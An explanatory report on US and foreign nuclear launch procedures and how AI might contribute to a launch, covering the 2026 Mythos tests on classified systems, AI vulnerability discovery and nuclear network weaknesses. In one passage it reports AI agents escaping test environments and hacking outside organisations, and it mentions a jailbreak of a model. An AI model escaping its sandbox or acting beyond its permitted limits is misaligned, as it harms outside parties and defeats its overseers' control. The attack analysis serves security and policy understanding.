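# AI, nuclear launch codes and false data: could AI start a nuclear war?

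## How a nuclear launch is ordered and what the codes do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and radio links that a country's leaders use to learn of a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send orders to nuclear forces. The American version has about 250 separate systems, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They include satellites, radars, bunkers, aircraft and radio networks, and nobody designed them as a whole. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that the armed services have been adding to since the 1950s.

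AI might start a nuclear war in two ways. An AI system might obtain the authority to launch or find a way around it, or people might use AI to make false information that pushes rival governments into a war neither of them wanted. The American launch system relies on a chain of people who check one another with several kinds of secret, which people often call "the launch codes" as if they were all the same thing. It has no red button on the president's desk and no string of characters that fires the missiles for whoever types it in, though films usually show one or the other.

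According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Specialists call the conflict between these two requirements the always/never dilemma. An extra lock makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also adds another point at which a genuine order could fail.

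### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council decision. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's consent, and neither Congress nor the generals can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). The process can start with the military alerting the president to an attack or with the president asking the military for a strike. Cold War planners designed the procedure around the first case because they feared a surprise Soviet attack above all.

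The process begins with early warning, in which satellites and radars detect missile launches and specialist centres interpret the data. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute. The engines burn out after a few minutes, and roughly ten minutes after launch, large ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts begin tracking the missile. Officers check that the satellites and radars agree, because the two work on different physical principles. The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which commands US nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, often called the war room.

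If the warning crews report medium or high confidence in an attack, officers get the president on a secure line, along with whichever senior advisers they can reach. Blair (2018), a former missile launch officer, reported in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in some exercises and real alerts over the previous decade, no adviser joined in time, which left the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. Once the discussion turns to nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference run by the war room. The president can choose from a short list of prepared attacks, which one former military aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. An aide carries the list everywhere in a briefcase, the "football". Knight-Boyle writes that the briefcase also holds communications equipment, but Blair writes that it does not, as do Lewis and Tertrais (2019) in *The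 Finger on the Button*.

The president must then prove their identity. An officer in the war room reads out a challenge, and the president answers from a plastic card called the "biscuit". This is authentication, which means checking that a message really comes from the person or post given as its sender. If the answer matches, the war room writes the order as an emergency action message, a coded message reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the war plan, the time to fire, a code to show that the order is genuine and codes to unlock the weapons. The war room sends it directly to the missile, submarine and bomber crews over several channels.

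The crews receive the order as a message containing a code, without hearing the president's voice. To check it, they open a safe, take out a card from what the military calls the Sealed Authenticator System, and compare it with the code. For the land-based Minuteman missiles, Knight-Boyle describes a voting system. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of fifty missiles. A crew that accepts the order enters the plan and unlocks the missiles, and at the appointed time its two officers turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if all six officers in the other three crews refuse. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the firing key, and the launch reportedly needs four people. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

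An unprompted order from the president would follow the same steps, but without the time pressure. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that officers would stop to ask why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. Blair was less reassured, because the message normally goes from the war room straight to the crews, so a senior commander who objected would almost certainly be too late. But Blair did say that submarines that received a launch order with no earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm it. Officers would presumably be just as suspicious of a forged order that arrived in a calm period, but less so during a crisis.

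### What a thief of each code could do

The code on the biscuit identifies the president to the war room but does not launch missiles. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw out his clothes with the card still in them; the FBI recovered it from a bin. A thief with a current card would still have to reach the war room over a presidential line and convince the officers there that he or she was the president. The code also reportedly changes every day, so a stolen card should soon stop working. The more serious danger of a lost card may be that a real president cannot prove his or her identity to order a launch during an attack.

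Message authenticators matter more for a forged order, since crews use them to check that an order is genuine. The crews keep one set in their safes, and the command centres hold the matching set. Blair stressed that the president holds none of the codes in a launch order. The Pentagon war room and its alternates, including STRATCOM, hold them all. Somebody who stole only an authenticator could not fire a missile, because a usable order also needs the unlock codes, the right format and access to the military's transmission channels. An intruder who controlled a command centre's message system would be much closer to sending a usable order. Blair wrote of a growing danger that hackers could generate false presidential commands, and saw this as a reason to make the defence secretary confirm that any order for a first strike had come from the president. Mistakes can also happen at this point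 in the chain. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) mentions an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

The remaining codes unlock weapons. A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) says the lock should keep out enemy states, terrorists, rogue American troops and America's allies, who were the original worry. A stolen code is useless without a weapon, and even a thief with both would face further switches inside a modern weapon. One opens only for a signal that a person must enter and that designers are not allowed to store in the weapon. Another typically opens only when the warhead's sensors detect the motions of a real flight.

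It is harder to establish how much these locks matter on missiles that are ready to fire. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, technicians unlock the permissive action links on silo and submarine missiles before they fit the warheads. Knight-Boyle, however, writes that the launch order carries codes for both missiles and warheads. Some of the disagreement is probably about names. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) uses "use control" as an umbrella term for locks in the warhead, coded devices elsewhere in the weapon system, and procedures. Blair spread the well-known story that the launch code was once eight zeros. Bellovin objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused permissive action links with other use controls. Lewis and Tertrais report that submarines were the last US force to get a device that stops the crew from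 launching without a coded order from outside, and that they received it around 1997.

An attacker who could never fire a nuclear weapon might still do damage by stopping its owner from firing it, or by making the owner fear that this could happen. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires protection against such "denial of authorized use" as well as against unauthorised use.

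In addition to the codes, launches are protected by the two-person rule, which takes several forms. Two people may have to act at the same moment, as with the launch keys, or a second official may have to be present to verify what the first one does. A state may also run separate chains of command for missiles and for warheads. The US military screens everyone who works near nuclear weapons and never lets anyone approach a weapon alone. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a launch, which belongs to one person at the top, from the physical ability to carry it out, which is spread over several people much further down. These safeguards protect well against a single rogue or confused officer, or a thief who has only one secret, but much less well against a false message that both officers believe.

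### How much time the president has

Most arguments about accidental nuclear war depend on how fast the launch process has to happen. Blair (2019) described the sequence of events for a Russian missile that takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are |
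| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates; between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and authenticates |
| 18 to 20 | The war room sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
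| 22 to 27 | US missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

If the first warheads arrive at minute 27 and launching the missiles from their silos takes five minutes, the launches have to start by minute 22. Authentication, transmission and the crews' checks take another five minutes, so the president must decide by minute 17. The briefing ends at minute 10, which leaves seven minutes for the decision. On the slowest radar timing, radar doesn't confirm the satellites' report until minute 15, two minutes before the deadline.

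Other estimates are similar or shorter. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give the president less than ten minutes. Blair (2018) wrote of six minutes or less, after a briefing that might last thirty seconds, and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative allows two or three minutes at best. The estimates seem to differ mainly over how long it takes to establish that an attack is real. Little time could be saved in the last steps. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, Lewis puts the launch procedure itself at two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarines.

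A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in fifteen minutes. The same subtraction then puts the deadline at minute 5, four minutes before the briefing would begin. On Blair's timings, a president could not launch all the silo missiles before such an attack landed unless officers skipped steps in the procedure.

The deadline applies only to the silo missiles and to whatever part of the command system an attack would destroy. Submarines at sea would survive, and in Blair's timeline they start firing only at minute 35, after Russian warheads have begun to explode, so a president can wait. Defenders of the present system make this point, and add that a president and the advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Blair answered that the procedure itself pushes the president toward launching. General Lee Butler, a former head of the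 strategic forces, said that the military had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Blair called this "jamming" the president, and found that exercises still rehearsed it. No president has had to decide while warheads appeared to be in the air, so there is no record to show which side is right. Congress took the problem seriously enough to request, in its defence act for fiscal year 2019, the study by Chambers, Warden and colleagues on ways to give the president more time.

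A deception aimed at a president in these minutes would have to hold up for less than a quarter of an hour, so it could work even if an investigation would later expose it.

### Who gives the order in other countries

Lewis and Tertrais compared all nine nuclear-armed states in 2019. In Russia, the president decides whether to launch. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the permission together, and the General Staff, which holds the codes, sends the launch order. Outsiders do not know whether the president could launch if the other two refused. Communication briefcases called Cheget link the leaders. Russia also has Perimeter, a last-resort system for retaliation after the leadership has been cut off.

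All of the United Kingdom's nuclear weapons are on submarines, and only the prime minister can authorise a launch. Two people authenticate the order at each stage of the chain of command. British submarines don't have permissive action links, which the Ministry of Defence has justified by citing the number of people on board who must act together to launch. Each prime minister also writes a letter to every submarine commander for use if the government has been destroyed. The prime minister may name deputies, whose identities are secret, who could take the decision instead.

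China's forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission is formally a collective body, but Lewis and Tertrais thought the decision to launch would probably be Xi's alone. China uses special codes and multi-step checks, and several steps need two officers. In 2019 it still kept warheads apart from missiles, which is impossible on a submarine on patrol. It was unclear who would control the submarines' missiles or who would take over if Xi were incapacitated.

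In France, the president has the power to order a nuclear launch, and the head of the president's personal military staff reportedly adds a separate code to authenticate the order. A "security chain", which usually includes a special unit of gendarmes, verifies the order, and a separate chain carries it out. The arrangements for succession in an emergency are secret.

A trick that worked against one of these systems might not work against another. Outsiders can judge the American safeguards far better than the Chinese or Russian ones because so many former US officials have talked about them.

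### Three routes from AI to a launch

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Given a goal and tools such as a browser or a command line, it can work as an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps on its own and may move across several systems.

American officers want to use AI in parts of the nuclear command system, but not to decide whether to use the weapons. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, reported on a panel at which Major General Ty Neuman proposed that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the leadership to the forces. Another general on the panel promised that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapons. Six months later, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general,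 wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, which is hard to reconcile with Neuman's proposal. Shanahan was more worried about AI in the surrounding intelligence and surveillance systems, where it could shape what leaders believe without their knowing that AI was involved.

One of three ways AI could contribute to a launch is by breaking into the chain of command or forging part of it, for instance by sending the launch crews a message that passes their checks. An AI system would need several secrets that different people guard in different places, and the crews would then have to act.

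An AI system would not need to steal launch codes if a government gave it a role in the launch process, by letting it assess warnings, route orders or, at the extreme, decide whether to launch.

AI could also mislead the people who hold the authority to launch, through false sensor data, a faked video of a rival leader or a mistaken intelligence summary. The president would then read from the real card, the war room would send a genuine message, and the crews would correctly accept it.

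## The 2026 test of an AI model against classified US systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so in hours rather than weeks. Warner, a Democrat and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and sets security rules for the government's most sensitive networks. The model was Mythos, built by the American company Anthropic. An AI system would have to do something similar to break into a nuclear chain of command, so it matters whether Warner's description was accurate.

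### What officials said and left out

Warner mentioned the test almost in passing, while arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before their release. The hearing was mainly about AI and the economy, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026). *The Economist* quoted the remark three days later. Social media users then turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, replied that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats.

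On 23 June, a US official anonymously gave a second account to the Associated Press, in a story carried by SecurityWeek as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The testing took place through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations early access to the model so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

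The two accounts agree that Mythos was fast but differ over whether it got in. Warner's account is second-hand, and nobody has published Rudd's own words. The official is anonymous but distinguishes between finding flaws and using them to break in, which matters to people who do this work. Both accounts could be true, since the official never said that the testers failed to break in later. The safest reading is that Mythos quickly found real flaws in secret systems, and that how far anyone got by using them is unknown.

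Among other unknowns, nobody has said officially whether the testers worked on live networks or on copies. Straight Arrow reported that the NSA had used Mythos to probe its own classified networks, while *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems*, in Tom's Hardware, referred to "simulated" conditions, a word missing from Joshi's published comment. Whether the networks were live would change what the result means, because security staff might have noticed and stopped an intrusion on a live network, while a copy may have no such staff.

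It is also not public whether the testers gave Mythos the source code, the human-readable text of a program. A foreign attacker would often have only the finished program, which is harder to search for mistakes. The starting point matters even more. If the testers began on a computer inside a classified network, they skipped what is probably the hardest step for an outsider, because the government keeps such networks apart from the internet. It is also unknown how many human experts helped and what Rudd counted as a "system". No official has said that the targets included any part of the nuclear command system.

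Tom's Hardware suggested that the test explains the government's 12 June export order barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. Anthropic gave a different explanation, saying that officials had described a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, which had led Fable 5 to point out a few minor, known bugs. The order came a day after Warner spoke, but the timing is weak evidence that the test prompted it.

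The government's actions are better evidence that it took the model seriously. The Pentagon had labelled Mythos a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its AI, but it kept using the model to look for vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, possibly to get into Chinese and Iranian networks.

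### From a flaw to a break-in

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its owner never intended. For example, a program might reserve a fixed amount of memory for an incoming message but never check the message's length, so a message that is too long overwrites other data. Specialists find such mistakes by reading the code for unsafe assumptions and trying unusual inputs. A language model with the right tools can also read part of the code, propose a possible flaw, write and run a test, and use the result to choose what to try next. Its operators can run many copies at once.

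An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to get access to the machine or take it over. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a sophisticated exploit takes days or weeks of human effort. A single flaw is often not enough, because well-made software has several layers of protection. A web browser, for instance, runs pages inside a "sandbox", a closed compartment that should keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos combined four flaws to get out of a browser's sandbox and gain greater privileges on the operating system.

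An attacker with a working exploit must still find a machine that has the flaw, deliver the exploit to it, and move from there through the network to the target. The owner may have repaired the flaw or may notice the intruder. The official's claim did not cover these later steps, because the official told the Associated Press that finding vulnerabilities was different from exploiting them.

Anthropic announced the first version of the model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. AI models had already been improving quickly at finding software flaws. IAPS dates the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model to 2024, and reports that the counts were in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 such vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic then reported that Mythos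 Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* lists some of the company's examples. One flaw had been in an operating system known for its security for 27 years. Another was in a line of code that had passed five million tests. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

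These figures come from Anthropic, which built the model. Outsiders could check few of them at the time because 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic could not safely publish the details. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a more independent test on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never got past step 22. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small company networks with weak security on its own. Neither Mythos nor any other model finished the attack in a separate simulation of operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery such as power plants.

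A small, badly defended company is very different from a classified network, so the institute's findings do not support the literal reading of Warner's remark. But they date from April and probably understate what is possible now. The institute found that raising the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) a model could process from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. IAPS pointed out that models also do better inside purpose-built hacking systems, and cited a British government estimate that these abilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, they would have doubled twice between April and December.

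Mythos may not have been unusually capable. More than 100 security specialists, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the Trump administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The signatories wanted the government to lift its export order, so they had a reason to play down the difference between Mythos and other models, and in the British results Mythos did beat the next best model at carrying out a full attack. Still, many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. If the signatories were right, restricting one company's product would do little to protect a secret network. IAPS estimated in the spring that foreign adversaries could match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner.

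By September 2026, several leading AI companies had also disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). Anthropic had just reported a fourth such incident, which it had missed on its first review. Nothing public suggests that any of these agents came near a military command system.

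### The tenfold rise in unknown flaws

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, told a conference on 10 September that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten". A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when attackers learn of it. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026) presented this as a tenfold rise in flaws in the Pentagon's own networks. As quoted by DefenseScoop, however, Stanton was referring to zero-days in general, and he gave no starting date or source for the count. His remark is much better evidence of how the person responsible for these networks sees the problem than of how much the number of flaws has grown.

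The rise matters, Stanton said, because an attacker can use AI to combine several seemingly insignificant flaws into a serious attack. Defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities and leave the small ones for later, an approach that no longer works well. Stanton also said the Pentagon had put off maintaining its networks for three decades because it never treated them with the care it gives to a tank or a ship. Raw Story, drawing on the *Washington Post*, reported that government auditors examined 24 Pentagon computing programmes in 2025 and found that two had no strategy for cybersecurity risk.

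### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

These flaws are all mistakes in particular programs, and programmers can fix them one at a time. In December 2026, two AI companies announced a discovery in the mathematics that many programs share.

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but if the numbers are big enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product with an ordinary computer. Methods of this kind let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and let a sender sign a message so the recipient can check where it came from. If somebody finds a shortcut for the hard direction, every system built on that calculation becomes weaker at once, even if its programmers made no mistakes.

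On 5 December Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but that there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name an algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so the prime-number example above may have nothing to do with what they found.

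The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics, and the companies said the discoveries do not affect these standards. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

On 2 December the NSA had already urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the post-quantum standards, ahead of a 1 January deadline mentioned in Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). In its notice, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, issued a statement saying they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's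 *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Perhaps the agencies had different users in mind. A shopper's card number loses its value within a few years, while a military secret may have to stay secret for decades, and the people trying to read it have far more money.

Neither the companies nor the agencies have publicly linked the weaknesses to nuclear systems. The NSA's notice probably covers nuclear command networks, because the legal definition of a national security system includes military command and control. Whether any of those networks uses the affected mathematics is secret.

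If the codes on the missile crews' authenticator cards are random characters, no discovery in mathematics will help an outsider guess them. It is harder to judge how vulnerable the data links that carry warnings and reports are, because they presumably rely on encryption that outsiders know little about.

*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. A state that stored American messages for years and then broke the encryption could read old plans and procedures, but to forge an order it would have to break a system that is still in use. The speed of the switch to quantum-resistant encryption therefore matters, and the NSA added that it may never be possible to secure some of the equipment people are buying today.

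### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

In the defensive test Warner described, the agencies found flaws in their own systems before any enemy did, as far as anyone knows. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly defend their cryptography research by arguing that finding flaws early gives defenders time to act. If attackers and defenders have equally good tools, it may seem that neither should have an advantage.

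An attacker can use a flaw as soon as there is a working exploit, but to fix the flaw somebody must write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. IAPS cited a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial machinery, in which only 15 percent installed repairs at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about having to stop the machines. Meanwhile, the average time between the public disclosure of a flaw and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026.

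Hackers have also used AI in real attacks. IAPS described a campaign in early 2026 in which one person, reportedly using AI for much of the work, got into hundreds of servers at nine Mexican government organisations in under two months. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* that AI also played a part in recent break-ins to US and Canadian systems, and that NATO's defenders were using it to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

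Defenders do have some advantages. They can give a model their source code and a map of the network, which an attacker has to steal or work out. They can also test far more often than before, because a thorough simulated attack used to need scarce and expensive specialists. Many of the flaws models are now finding are old mistakes, so defenders who get through the next few years and fix them could end up with safer software than they have ever had. But that depends on getting the tools in time. In April 2026 more than 40 companies and organisations had Mythos, but the US agency responsible for protecting civilian infrastructure did not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

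The owners of a secret network have defensive advantages over a hospital or a water company. They decide who may connect to it, they can keep its software out of an enemy's hands, and in the United States they have had early access to the best models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* that hackers got into an unclassified system used by American intelligence agencies in November 2026, and that a person familiar with the matter said the disruption had not affected classified systems. The separation between the classified and unclassified systems seems to have held, although there is no public account of the intruders trying to cross it or using AI.

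Secret networks are hard to repair. Many run old or custom-built software, and IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from a security research firm, notes that AI speeds up the search for flaws in the systems that are hardest to modernise. The firm advised isolating such systems and dividing networks into sealed-off parts during the slow upgrades. Stanton has similarly complained that the military's networks differ too much from one another for defenders to move at the necessary speed, according to Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*. On this evidence, defenders of secret networks can probably find flaws at least as well as their enemies can, but they will be slower to remove them. Attackers will therefore gain more for some years, though they still have to get inside a network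 before they can use any of these flaws.

Defenders could close part of the gap by letting AI agents make repairs without waiting for a person. The US Army has already planned an entire cyber protection team of agents, as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Stanton wants more automation but will not allow an agent onto the network unless its operators understand what it is doing. Stanton gave the example of a soldier under fire whose radio goes dead because an agent changed a setting somewhere else. On a nuclear network, a change like that could stop a genuine launch order from getting through.

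## The 2010 loss of contact with fifty US missiles, and the security of nuclear networks

The US military has already lost contact with some of its nuclear missiles, though neither an enemy nor an AI system caused it. At about two in the morning on 23 October 2010, a lieutenant at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming phoned a remote command centre to report that fifty Minuteman missiles had stopped communicating with the launch crews' computers. The lieutenant admitted to having "no idea what's happening right now", according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*. The fifty missiles were one-ninth of the country's land-based force, and the crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem.

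The missiles belonged to one squadron, whose five underground launch centres normally control ten missiles each. The centres constantly check the missiles' condition, taking turns so that their signals don't collide. That night one centre transmitted out of turn. An Air Force spokesman compared the result to fifty people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The crews worked around the interference by transferring all fifty missiles to a single centre. Investigators later traced the fault to a replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch from being fully seated in its slot, according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*.

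A loose card had caused the same problem in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations from that incident. One was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing any, to check that none stuck out. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on new software and on equipment to detect this kind of jam and hold the cards in place, according to *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020).

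### What still worked, and what the review found

Officials said at the time that the public had never been in danger. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reported that security forces checked all fifty silos with cameras and then in person, which took several hours, and that an aircraft crew could have taken over from the ground crews if the president had ordered a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* put the loss at about 3 percent of the warheads that were ready to use and pointed out that the missiles could not have launched themselves.

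Blair, the former launch officer, was more alarmed. In a *New York Times* article that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), he wrote that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's orders, or told whether an enemy was trying to fire them. The two accounts are compatible because the officials included the aircraft, while Blair described what the crews underground could see and do.

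The outage also disabled one of the safeguards against an unauthorised launch, although it seemed only to make a launch harder. The ground centres normally send a continuous signal that stops the missiles from obeying launch commands from aircraft, but they could not send it during the outage. Borja points out that if somebody had imitated the aircraft's launch command, the centres could not have stopped it. The impostor would still have needed the right codes.

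President Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses, code-named Red Domino, whose conclusions are still classified. Blair, citing officials involved, reported that the investigators found internet connections at the Minuteman silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. But Lieutenant General James Kowalski, whose command was responsible for the missiles, told senators that a year-long study, possibly the same one, had found Minuteman "invulnerable" to anyone trying to get into its command and control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Secure*. The command had also closed gaps in some supporting systems.

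These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the flaw Blair described would have disabled missiles without firing them, and Kowalski's claim was about the system that fires them. Still, no test can justify the word "invulnerable", since testers can report only that they failed to get in.

### Launching missiles, blocking them and creating doubt

An intruder in a nuclear network could try to launch a weapon, stop the owner from launching one, or make the owner doubt that the weapons would work. Launching one is by far the hardest because the intruder would need all the codes, the right format and a trusted channel at once. The president's code reportedly exists only in physical form, so nobody could copy it from a computer. Borja reviewed the published weaknesses of the land-based missiles and found no way for an attacker to use them to retarget and launch one. Lindsay, in *Cyber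 Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thought most nuclear states had some ability to get into one another's command systems, but that the difficulty of doing so remotely and controlling the systems covertly "cannot be overstated".

The most worrying case on the public record dates from the mid-1990s. According to Blair, the Pentagon discovered a flaw that could have let outside hackers take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine, which sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Controlling the transmitter would not have given them the codes for a valid order, but the Navy was worried enough to require submarine crews to confirm any unexpected launch order through a second source.

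Blocking a launch is much easier than causing one, because a single failure between the president and the missile can be enough. The 2010 circuit card fault was an accidental example. In 2015 Pentagon testers examined new terminals that link command posts and aircraft to military satellites, and found that some nuclear emergency messages arrived corrupted or never arrived. But an attacker who hoped to escape retaliation would have to block far more of the arsenal, since the 2010 fault left 400 other land-based missiles, the submarines and the bombers unaffected. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, considers the most dangerous possibility to be a flaw hidden in a part that many weapons share, such as a computer chip, though planting such a flaw would take years.

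Doubt is the easiest harm to cause. An intruder may only have to leave traces for the owner to find, and sometimes the owner's inspectors raise the doubt themselves. In 2013, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported after an 18-month study that the United States "cannot be confident" that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative later stressed that these systems included nuclear ones, so commanders might stop trusting the warnings they received or their control of their own weapons.

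Schneider expects attacks that undermine trust in nuclear systems to be more likely and more dangerous than attacks that disable equipment. An operator who catches a few false readings may stop believing the true ones. Leaders who fear losing control of their forces might put them on higher alert, or let lower-ranking officers fire without further orders. Both steps would help a country retaliate after an attack, but they would also make an accidental launch more likely.

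In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, which is central to deterrence. AI models that find software flaws as quickly as Mythos reportedly did in classified systems could make it riskier to rely on this capability. A government could once hope that an obscure flaw in its nuclear network would stay hidden for decades, but it now has to consider that a rival's model may already have found it.

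But a rival that believes it can block retaliation cannot fully test this without attacking, and if it is wrong about a single submarine it could lose several cities. Such models therefore don't give anyone a good reason to strike first, but an overconfident leader might do so anyway. Schneider cites war games in which players with a secret cyber weapon became overconfident, and considers this especially dangerous when the weapon threatens the other side's ability to retaliate.

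### Air gaps, old computers and commercial parts

An air gap, one of several barriers between outside hackers and a nuclear network, physically separates the network from the internet and other networks. It keeps out remote hackers, but fails if someone connects infected equipment. In 2008 the Pentagon discovered self-spreading malware on its secret and top-secret networks. An authorised user had probably plugged in an infected USB stick, and the Pentagon banned the sticks for more than a year. Two years later, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a virus that the United States and Israel had allegedly built to sabotage an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, whose computers were also cut off from the internet. Borja notes that by 2013 the United States had not fully checked whether its nuclear networks could withstand a comparable attack.

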